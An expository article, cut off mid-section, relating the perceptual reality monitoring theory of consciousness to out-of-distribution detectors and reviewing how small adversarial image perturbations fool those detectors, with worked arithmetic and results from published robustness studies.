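# Adversarially fooled out-of-distribution detectors and the fallibility of reality monitors

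## Reality monitors and out-of-distribution detectors

Perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) is a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and the philosopher Matthias Michel. It holds that a perceptual state is phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it, when a brain mechanism called the reality monitor marks the state as a reliable reflection of the world. In machine learning, an out-of-distribution detector scores how closely each input to a neural network resembles the network's training data and rejects inputs that score too low. Both mechanisms separate signals that a system should rely on from signals that it should not, so the detector is a possible artificial counterpart of the monitor. The comparison faces a difficulty because very small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a detector wrongly accept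 or reject it.

### Which neural activity to believe

Different neurons in the visual system respond to different features, such as edges at a particular angle, leftward motion, or faces. But they can also be active when those features aren't in front of the eyes. Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* gives three examples. First, neurons fire spontaneously, and face-selective cells can do so at rates as high as those a real face produces. Second, visual areas also carry the contents of working memory. If someone looks at five objects and then has to remember them through ten seconds of distraction, researchers can still read the objects' identities and locations from activity in those areas. Third, expecting a stimulus can activate its representation before it arrives. Scientific American also reports that picturing an apple triggers brain activity surprisingly similar to that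 of seeing one.

A person who believed all of this activity would find faces in noise and dogs wherever a dog was likely to be. Similar neural events must therefore sometimes have different effects on belief. According to PRM, a monitor sits between perception and the rest of cognition and keeps internally generated signals from having the effects that signals from the outside world should have. It monitors first-order representations, which are perceptual states about the world, such as one representing a red dot. Its output is a higher-order representation, a representation of another representation.

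Some signals never reach the monitor because they are too weak, too brief, or have no route to it. Michel thinks the monitor most likely assesses the rest by combining several cues, of which perhaps the most important is the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far current activity departs from the usual background. Suppose a group of neurons fires at 30 spikes per second. If the background averages 10 and typically varies by 5, the activity is above average by four times the typical variation and probably has an outside cause. If the background averages 25 with the same variation, the same 30 spikes are above average by only one times that variation and are little evidence of an outside cause. So the monitor has to track the noise level or, as Michel finds more plausible, make assumptions about it.

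Control is another cue, because a signal that changes with the person's intentions is more likely to come from inside the brain. This cue is not conclusive, since people also change what they see by moving their eyes. Predictability helps too. Signals that arise in the brain involuntarily are usually less predictable than signals from the world, so an erratic signal is more likely to be internal.

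The monitor outputs a pointer and an assessment of reliability. In computer science, a pointer is a symbol that gives the address where some information is stored. If a computer stores today's date at address 100, a pointer to 100 refers to the date without containing it. Similarly, if the activity at neural address 101 represents a red dot, the monitor's output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". The output doesn't represent redness, so the system that forms beliefs follows the pointer to the original representation to find the content.

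A favorable verdict produces a strong disposition to believe that the red dot exists, which persists even when the person has good reason to think that there is no dot. Michel illustrates this with an imaginary robot that has noisy color sensors and a rational system for forming beliefs. When its monitor accepts a stray signal from the red sensor, the robot might report that it knows nothing red is present but still has the urge to believe otherwise. According to PRM, the same mechanism separates conscious from unconscious perception. If some dysfunction kept the red-dot activity from engaging the monitor, the person might still see the dot unconsciously, but would have no disposition to believe in it.

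Reasonable evidence suggests that the brain has a mechanism of roughly this kind. Michel cites a 2017 study by Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo in which activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, differed between items that subjects were perceiving and items they were holding in memory. Scientific American describes a more recent study, published in the journal *Neuron*, that identified one brain region generating a "reality signal" and another that evaluates it. These findings support the existence of a circuit that distinguishes perception from memory or imagination, but the further claim that the circuit's output makes a perception conscious is more contested. Researchers also disagree about the signal itself. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters contrast PRM, which posits a dedicated monitoring signal, with a rival higher-order account in which the vividness of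 the representation is the main cue.

### Indicators of consciousness

PRM describes the monitor by what it computes, so one can ask whether a machine has one. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) made such questions more systematic by surveying scientific theories of consciousness and drawing from them fourteen indicators, features that make a system a better candidate for consciousness. Four of these come from computational higher-order theories, chiefly PRM, and the comparison with detectors depends on two of those four.

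HOT-1 is the possession of "generative, top-down or noisy perception modules". A monitor has work to do only where perceptual activity can have more than one source, and HOT-1 captures that precondition. HOT-2 is "metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise", where "metacognitive" means directed at the system's own states. HOT-2 expresses the main condition that these theories place on consciousness. HOT-1 carries less weight: Butlin and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary for consciousness without making consciousness much more likely in isolation. (HOT-3 adds that the monitor must feed a general system for belief and action.)

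An indicator raises the probability of consciousness if the theory behind it is right. The journal version of the work, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents indicators in this spirit, as a means to "inform credences", or degrees of belief, about whether particular systems are conscious. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on the approach, which it describes as drawing on higher-order theories among others, writes the reasoning in odds form. With C for "the system is conscious" and I for "the system displays the indicator",

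$$\frac{P(C\mid I)}{P(\neg C\mid I)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(I\mid C)}{P(I\mid \neg C)}.$$

Suppose someone puts the odds that a certain machine is conscious at 1 to 99, and thinks the indicator is three times as likely in a conscious machine as in an unconscious one. Finding the indicator raises the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent. No one knows the true ratio between those two likelihoods, because measuring it would require machines that researchers had already established to be conscious or unconscious.

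The exercise also rests on computational functionalism, the thesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues adopt it as a working hypothesis. Such assumptions can greatly change the results. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combined indicator evidence with different starting credences in different theories, and their illustrative assessments of current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8.

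Butlin and colleagues sketch how engineers might build a system with HOT-2. A first-order network processes sensory data in a series of layers. Second-order networks each monitor one layer and output the probability that its representation is accurate. These second-order networks can learn directly from feedback about past errors when it is available. Otherwise, they might learn to predict upcoming activity from past activity and treat large prediction errors as a sign of unreliability.

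Deciding whether a system fits the wording of HOT-2 takes some interpretation, as Butlin and colleagues acknowledge for their indicators generally. The online essay *Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs* tried to test language models for HOT-2 by looking for a capability that would require a monitor. Its main lesson was that words such as "metacognition" and "introspection" need more conceptual work before they apply clearly to such models.

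### How detectors score familiarity

Out-of-distribution detectors were developed because a classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to any input, even an object of a kind absent from its training. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) shows a street scene in which a leading vision network labels a stroller as a motorcycle, an error that could matter a good deal for a self-driving car. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out standard tasks and measures for detecting such cases, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

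Every detector of this type computes a familiarity score *s*(*x*) for an input *x*. A higher score means a more familiar input. An outlier is an input of a kind missing from the training data. Much of the field computes the score in one of three ways.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's own score uses the classifier's output. For each class *c* the network produces a number *a<sub>c</sub>*, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability:

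$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}},\qquad s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c\,p(c\mid x).$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the score is 0.67. If the first logit rises to 4, the score rises to 0.94. Because the exponential function grows so fast, modest changes in the logits can change the probabilities a lot, and the probabilities are a poor measure of how much confidence a prediction deserves. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random static to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top predictions had an average probability of 91 percent. The score is still useful because real digits tend to get higher values.

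Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved the measurement from the output to the network's internal features. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of activations in the layer before the output. From the training data one computes the mean μ<sub>c</sub> of these lists for each class, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around their class means. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

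$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\max_c\,-\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right).$$

The inverse matrix makes the distance depend on how much variation is normal in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4, or 1. The same offset along the second gives 4/0.25, or 16, so the input counts as much more unusual. The full version of the method computes such a score at every layer and takes a weighted sum. It also slightly changes each input's pixels in the direction that raises the score, because this separated familiar inputs from outliers more clearly in Lee and colleagues' tests. Tiny pixel changes can therefore affect detection even in ordinary use.

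A detector can also learn the distinction outright. In a generative adversarial network, a generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into synthetic data, while a discriminator *D* learns to tell real data from synthetic. *D*(*x*) is the probability that the discriminator gives to *x* being real, and Kong and Ramanan use it directly as the familiarity score, *s<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) = *D*(*x*). Their training objective is

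$$\max_D\min_G\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\log\left(1-D(\bar{x})\right)\right]+\lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

The first term rewards the discriminator for high scores on training data *x*, the second for low scores on real outliers *x̄*, if any are available, and the third for low scores on the generator's fakes. The generator works against the third term by trying to produce fakes that the discriminator scores highly. The weights λ<sub>o</sub> and λ<sub>G</sub> set how much the real outliers and the fakes count.

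Earlier attempts to use discriminators in this way mostly performed badly. If the generator becomes good enough, its fakes are indistinguishable from training data and the discriminator can no longer separate anything. Kong and Ramanan avoided this by saving versions of the discriminator during training and choosing the one that did best on a small set of real outliers. They also trained it on features from an existing classifier instead of raw pixels, which made it similar to the second-order networks that Butlin and colleagues describe.

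PRM took some of its vocabulary from machine learning. Michel calls the reality monitor a "discriminator" after the component of a generative adversarial network, and likens the sensory systems to the generator. Butlin and colleagues, following Lau, also compare the artificial discriminator to the monitor that PRM posits.

### Thresholds and errors

To turn the score into a decision, the designer picks a threshold τ. The detector accepts an input if *s*(*x*) is at least τ and otherwise rejects it. The corresponding quantity in the psychology of perception is the criterion, the level of evidence above which a monitor accepts a signal. The detector can err by accepting an outlier (a false acceptance) or rejecting a familiar input (a false rejection). The brain's monitor can likewise take an internally generated signal as real or dismiss a real one as noise or imagination. Raising the threshold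 reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the opposite.

Papers on detection often use the term "false positive" instead, but it can refer to opposite errors. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses it for an outlier that the detector accepts. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), where a high score marks an outlier, uses it for a familiar input that the detector flags.

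Researchers often report a detector's performance by setting the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, then counting the outliers it catches. Lee and colleagues did this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using pictures of house numbers as outliers. The maximum softmax probability caught 32 percent of them. The plain Mahalanobis score caught 55 percent, and the full version, which combines all layers and adjusts the inputs, caught 96 percent.

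The other common measure avoids choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\left(s(x_{\text{in}})>s(x_{\text{out}})\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\left(s(x_{\text{in}})=s(x_{\text{out}})\right).$$

If a detector scores two familiar inputs 0.9 and 0.6 and two outliers 0.7 and 0.2, it ranks the familiar input above the outlier in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier could give static an average probability of 91 percent and still separate digits from static with an AUROC of 0.90.

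Kong and Ramanan compared all three kinds of score on one task. They divided the classes of one dataset into a familiar group and an outlier group, for example the digits 0 to 5 and the digits 6 to 9. Telling the two groups apart is harder than telling photographs from house numbers, because the outliers look much like the training data.

| AUROC by dataset | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Trained discriminator |
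|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.886 | 0.866 | 0.988 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 0.757 | 0.752 | 0.973 |
| Photographs, more classes (TinyImageNet) | 0.577 | 0.712 | 0.907 |

The discriminator is Kong and Ramanan's own method, and they used real outliers to choose which version of it to keep, which may partly explain its lead. Neither of the other two scores consistently outperforms the other.

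### The question that fooled detectors raise

AUROC measures how well a detector separates familiar inputs from outliers when both are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) found that attacks markedly shift the scores of both familiar inputs and outliers, and that the changes to the image can be barely noticeable.

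This is awkward for anyone who hopes to find HOT-2 in existing machines. A detector that reads a network's features and returns one number is structured much like the second-order networks that Butlin and colleagues sketch. The match is imperfect even without an attack, because the detector measures familiarity rather than reality. A sharp photograph of an animal missing from the training data is an outlier, but it depicts the world accurately. Still, familiarity and reality both bear on whether the system should trust its own perceptual state, which is enough to make the detector a candidate for HOT-2.

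If an out-of-distribution detector is a candidate reality monitor, the next question is whether it still qualifies when changes a person barely notices can fool it. The wording of HOT-2 does not settle this, because it requires "distinguishing" reliable representations from noise but sets no error rate. One answer is that fooled detectors are disqualified, because a mechanism that such slight changes can overturn does not track reliability at all. Another is that they can still qualify, because PRM itself predicts such errors: any monitor must rely on assumptions about noise that are sometimes wrong. A third is that whether a detector counts as a reality monitor depends on how the rest of the system uses its outputs, not on its error rate.

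## How a small change to an image fools a detector

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to move a system's output as far as possible in the wrong direction. Raising an outlier's familiarity score can make the detector wrongly accept it, and lowering a familiar image's score can make the detector wrongly reject it. Researchers usually keep the change small by limiting how far any single pixel value may move, a limit called the perturbation budget, ε. A common budget is 8/255 of the full brightness range, or about 3 percent, which is 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 that ordinary image files use.

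A small change to an image can reverse a detector's verdict because the score depends on thousands of pixel values. Changing each pixel slightly has a tiny effect on the score, but these effects add up to a large one if they all move the score in the same direction. The arithmetic is clear in a detector much simpler than any real one.

### The worst change to a linear score

Suppose the familiarity score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

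$$S(x)=w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the brightness of the *i*-th value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed weight. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the score changes by *w*·δ, the sum of all the products *w<sub>i</sub>*δ<sub>i</sub>. Each product involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose the best change for each value separately. To raise the score, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every product then equals ε|*w<sub>i</sub>*|, the most it can be, and the total is

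$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad\text{reached at}\quad \delta_i=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i).$$

Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of three pixel values, with weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and each value can change by at most 0.1. The changes that raise the score most are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which raise it by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01, or 0.08. Reversing the sign of each change lowers the score by 0.08.

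A color image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the CIFAR photographs, has 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, a single value can move the score by only about 0.0003. All 3,072 together can move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

Whether 0.96 is a lot depends on how far apart the two groups of images are. Suppose familiar images score about 1.0, outliers score about 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The designed change lifts a typical outlier to 1.16, above the typical familiar image, and it can push a familiar image down to 0.04. The attacker doesn't even need the whole budget. An outlier has to gain only 0.4 to reach the threshold, which takes a budget of about 3.3/255. (In a real image, values that are already fully black or white can't move further in that direction, so the shift is somewhat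 smaller.)

### Why random noise does so little

Suppose that someone instead flips a coin for each pixel value and adds or subtracts ε accordingly. Every value changes by exactly as much as it did under the attack, and only the pattern of signs is different. About half of the changes now raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size, measured by the standard deviation, is

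$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.017.$$

The designed change shifts the score about 55 times as much as random noise typically does. Noise usually leaves the outlier from the example between 0.18 and 0.22, well below the threshold. Only about one random pattern in 30,000 would raise its score by even 0.07. Noise would have to move every value by about 184/255 to produce a typical shift of 0.4, and that would destroy the picture.

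The factor of 55 is the square root of 3,072. When *n* contributions of equal size all have the same sign, their sum grows in proportion to *n*. When their signs are random, it grows only in proportion to √*n*. The ratio between the two is therefore √*n*, and it rises with the number of inputs. For a gray image of 28 by 28 pixels it is 28, and for a color image of 384 by 384 pixels it is 665. Making all the weights smaller doesn't change the ratio, because it shrinks both shifts equally. Uneven weights do reduce it. In general the ratio is

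$$\frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}},$$

which equals √*n* when all the weights have the same size and falls to 1 when the score depends on a single pixel value. If the 3,072 weights followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 44.

A detector's tolerance of random noise is poor evidence that it will withstand designed changes. Nearly all random patterns have almost no net effect on the detector's score, so an engineer could test thousands of noisy images without coming close to the pattern that an attacker can calculate directly from the detector's weights.

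### From linear scores to deep networks

A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of pixels. Over a small enough region around an image, though, it behaves almost like one:

$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\nabla_x s(x)\cdot\delta.$$

The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*s*(*x*) gives how quickly the score changes as each pixel value changes. It takes the place of *w*, so the best small change adds or subtracts ε at each pixel value according to the sign of the gradient. Researchers call this one-step attack the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training a network, but varies the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. This normally requires access to those weights.

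Unlike *w*, the gradient differs from one image to the next, and it also shifts as the perturbation grows. One large step can thus overshoot the region where the linear approximation holds. Projected gradient descent, the standard stronger attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x_t+d\,\alpha\,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x s(x_t)\right)\right).$$

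The direction *d* is +1 for an outlier, whose score the attacker wants to raise, and −1 for a familiar image. The step size is α. The projection Π<sub>ε</sub> pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid brightness range. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues mostly used 10 steps of 2/255 each, with ε set to 8/255 and a random starting point inside the allowed range. If a pixel value starts at its original brightness and moves in the same direction at every step, it reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. If the gradient at that pixel changes sign, the value moves back.

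The method searches for a perturbation that fools the detector. Finding one proves that the detector is vulnerable, but if the search fails, a better search might still succeed.

The attack also has to target the detector's own score. In the linear case, a change designed for other weights *v* shifts *S* by ε times the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>* sign(*v<sub>i</sub>*), and much of that sum cancels unless *w* and *v* mostly agree in sign. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested changes of 1/255 that targeted the classifier's label and ignored the detector. Their CIFAR-10 detectors rejected at most 13 percent of these images, at a threshold that rejects 5 percent of ordinary familiar images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a detector whose training had included attacked images. Its AUROC was 0.81 when they attacked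 the classifier and 0.54 when they attacked the detector's score.

Deep networks also show the gap between designed and random changes. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) used GEN, a familiarity score that depends on how unevenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. They made 25 noisy copies of each image and took their median score. The median still separated CIFAR-10 from six outlier datasets with an AUROC of 0.84, even though the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. A designed change to the outliers of 8/255, less than a third of that, reduced the AUROC of plain GEN to 0.04. This is far worse than chance, and means that most outliers scored as more familiar than most CIFAR-10 images. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of random noise, because taking a median evens out the differences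 between individual noise patterns.

### How an attack can push AUROC to zero

An AUROC of 0.04 is far below the 0.5 that random guessing gives. Four made-up scores show how this can happen. Suppose an attacker can move any score by 0.4.

| | Familiar A | Familiar B | Outlier C | Outlier D | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Attack on outliers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
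| Attack on familiar images | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Attack on both | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Without an attack, both familiar images score higher than both outliers, so all four pairs are in the right order. Raising only the outliers puts one pair in the wrong order, because C overtakes B. Lowering only the familiar images does the same. When the attacker does both, each pair closes by 0.8, which is more than the largest original gap of 0.7, and every pair reverses. If Δ<sub>in</sub> is how far the attacker can lower a familiar image's score and Δ<sub>out</sub> is how far they can raise an outlier's, then, leaving ties aside,

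$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{attack}}=P\left(s(x_{\text{in}})-s(x_{\text{out}})>\Delta_{\text{in}}+\Delta_{\text{out}}\right).$$

Reversing the detector's verdicts would not help here, although it would normally make a detector with an AUROC of 0 as useful as a perfect one. The attacker knows which group each image belongs to and raises or lowers its score accordingly. If the attacker had raised all four scores by 0.4, their order would have stayed the same and the AUROC would still be 1. If an engineer reversed the detector, the attacker would reverse the perturbations too, and the detector would also get ordinary images wrong.

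An AUROC of 0.5 is an odd benchmark for a detector under attack. A useless detector that gives every image the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the attacker does, because its score never changes. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score does respond to the image and that the attacker can shift it by more than the natural gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. That AUROC does not measure how well the detector ranks unaltered images.

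### The first attacks on detectors

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked only outliers. They tested two detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. One was ODIN, which refines the maximum softmax probability by dividing the logits by a large constant and slightly adjusting each image before scoring it. The other used a classifier trained to spread its probabilities evenly across classes when shown synthetic outliers. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images. Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78 percent of the outliers from each source.

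Sehwag and colleagues then ran at least 100 steps of projected gradient descent on each outlier, pushing the network toward high confidence in a randomly chosen class. Because both detectors use confidence to measure familiarity, this also raised the familiarity score. At a budget of 8/255, ODIN accepted 69 to 82 percent of the altered images from three photograph collections, and 73 percent of altered handwritten digits. At 16/255, it accepted at least 97 percent from each of these sources. Results for images of pure random static varied by network, with ODIN accepting no more than about 4 percent of them with one network but close to 100 percent with another.

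The second detector seemed more robust. It accepted 42 to 47 percent of the altered photographs at a limit of 8/255, and doubling that limit hardly changed the rate. Even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit, the rate stayed below 100 percent. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the outlier with a familiar photograph that the detector accepts, so the shortfall must come from the attack's failure to find such images. The researchers suspected that this network's gradients gave the attack little useful information.

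Chen and colleagues attacked both groups at once, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, a single step on the brightness scale. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.92 to 0.10, averaged over six outlier datasets. For the Mahalanobis score it fell from 0.89 to 0.33, although this attack ignored the detector's adjustment of its inputs and may have been weaker as a result. Their best undefended detector on CIFAR-10 combined ODIN with a network trained partly on real outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, the attack raised the share of outliers this detector wrongly accepted from 4 percent to 99 percent.

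The size of the drop depended heavily on the data. When the familiar images were traffic signs, the same attack lowered the maximum softmax probability's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.73, while a network trained with real outliers stayed at 0.96. So an undefended detector can withstand a very small perturbation if the familiar and unfamiliar images start far enough apart. But when the familiar images came from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a network trained with real outliers fell from 0.88 to 0.03.

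One could argue that a familiar image stops being familiar once it is deliberately altered, so a detector is right to reject it. Chen and colleagues assume that a change too small to alter what the image shows can't turn a familiar image into an outlier, or the reverse. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, note that earlier work often counted attacked familiar images as outliers, and they object that this produces needless alarms. The dispute affects only false rejections, because an altered outlier that passes as familiar is an error on either view.

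### Larger networks and larger budgets

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested whether better networks would solve the problem on their own. It used a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network had trained first on a very large image collection and then on CIFAR-100. The outliers came from CIFAR-10, whose photographs look similar but belong to other classes. With the Mahalanobis score, the network separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.980, slightly above a human benchmark of about 0.96.

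Fort applied 30 small gradient-sign steps to 128 outliers and left the familiar images unchanged. At a budget of 1/255, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell to 0.413, and that of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.943 to 0.275. Fort also tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text and can detect outliers by comparing an image with the names of familiar and unfamiliar classes. Its AUROC fell from 0.947 to below 0.10. The attack also worked on an easier task, with pictures of house numbers as the outliers, where the AUROC of the transformer's Mahalanobis score fell from 0.994 to 0.345.

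Two modifications that take little compute helped. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the image's distance from the training data as a whole, ignoring classes, and kept an AUROC of 0.718 on the CIFAR task. Averaging the scores of two networks, both running at a lower resolution, raised this to 0.786. The relative score's advantage was much smaller on house numbers, where its AUROC ended at 0.432.

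In one of Fort's experiments, an attack was weaker when it controlled fewer pixels. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the CIFAR photographs, which are 32 by 32, have to be enlarged first. Fort compared attacking the enlarged image with attacking the original. At 1/255, the first attack reduced the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.413 and the second only to 0.931. In the linear picture, this may be because each original pixel spreads over a block of about 12 by 12 pixels in the enlarged image. The attacker has to change the whole block together, and positive and negative weights within it partly cancel. The plotted comparison uses only 32 attacked images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the difference agrees with the √*n* argument.

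Later in 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that earlier tests were too weak because they used small budgets or attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Their tests attacked each detector's score with a budget of 8/255 and averaged the results over eight outlier datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC of the undefended detectors was as follows.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on familiar images | Attack on outliers | Attack on both |
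|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| OpenGAN discriminator on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| OpenGAN discriminator on pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The transformer with Mahalanobis scoring, the best detector on unaltered images, ranked essentially every pair wrongly when both groups were attacked. The relative Mahalanobis score, which was the most robust in Fort's tests, did little better at this budget. As in the four-score example, attacking both groups does the most damage because it in effect doubles the attacker's budget.

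The Mahalanobis score was more vulnerable to attacks on familiar images, and the maximum softmax probability was more vulnerable to attacks on outliers. The likely reason for the first result is that an image's features can move away from the class means in many directions and without limit, but can get closer only by moving toward one of them. The second probably arises because a softmax probability can't exceed 1 and many familiar images are already near that limit, so an outlier that the attacker pushes to the limit will match or pass most of them.

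OpenGAN's feature-based discriminator scored higher than the other undefended detectors under the double attack, with an AUROC of 0.266. That figure needs some caution because Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed OpenGAN's own procedure and ran the network in training mode, where an image's score depends partly on the other images in its batch. For the discriminator that works directly on pixels, attacks on familiar images alone reduced the AUROC to 0.000.

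### Undefended detectors since 2022

More recent detectors without a defense are no safer. In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) tested a CLIP-based detector that scores an image by the entropy of its class probabilities, meaning how evenly they are spread over the classes. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into a familiar group and an outlier group. The detector's AUROC was 0.90 without an attack. It fell to 0.47 under attacks on familiar images, 0.14 under attacks on outliers, and 0.03 under attacks on both.

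*TriScore* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, compares its own detector with 15 others that also work on an already trained classifier. It doesn't adapt its attacks to each detector, so the results can't show how a detector would fare against an attacker who used that detector's score to guide the attack.

Stoica and colleagues did run attacks of that kind, as a baseline for their own defense. They used 40 steps of projected gradient descent, with three limits on the size of the change, and attacked either the familiar images or the outliers. They tested the maximum softmax probability, GEN (2023) and two newer methods. fDBD (2024) estimates how far an image lies from the boundaries between the classifier's classes. PRO (2025) alters each image in small steps that lower its score, then records the lowered score, because outliers' scores tend to fall more than those of familiar images.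 With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC under attack was as follows.

| Detector | Group under attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Familiar images | 0.684 | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| | Outliers | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| GEN | Familiar images | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.260 |
| | Outliers | 0.569 | 0.241 | 0.035 |
| fDBD | Familiar images | 0.762 | 0.589 | 0.355 |
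| | Outliers | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 |
| PRO with fDBD | Familiar images | 0.827 | 0.724 | 0.541 |
| | Outliers | 0.749 | 0.476 | 0.196 |

The newer methods do better than the maximum softmax probability at every budget, except that GEN is about level with it or slightly behind in four of the six comparisons. All of them fail at 8/255 when the attacker raises the scores of outliers. PRO's apparent gain in robustness is one-sided. Its own adjustments lower scores, which seems to give it some incidental protection when the attacker lowers the scores of familiar images, and it keeps an AUROC of 0.541 against that attack. When the attacker raises the scores of outliers, PRO is hardly better than fDBD alone. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the AUROC of all these detectors fell below 0.19 at the largest budget, whichever group was attacked.

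## The view that fooled detectors are disqualified

If barely visible changes to its input can fool a detector, it might be a poor reality monitor or not a reality monitor at all. The difference matters for HOT-2, the indicator that requires a mechanism for distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise, because a machine with a poor monitor arguably still has the indicator, while one with no monitor lacks it. On the strictest view, a detector that is so easy to fool isn't a monitor. One can build the case for this view from claims by machine learning researchers and philosophers about detectors, image classifiers and biological functions. The case consists of two arguments, one about what a monitor is for and the other about what a detector's score tracks.

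### What a monitor is for

Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the susceptibility of detectors to adversarial examples as "a violation of their purpose". Like Chen and colleagues, they assume that a small enough change leaves the meaning of an image intact, so a detector should judge the altered image correctly too. The complaint is more serious for a detector than for a classifier. A fooled classifier mislabels some pictures, but engineers add a detector to catch the inputs on which the classifier can't be trusted. A detector that misses misleading inputs has therefore failed at its only purpose.

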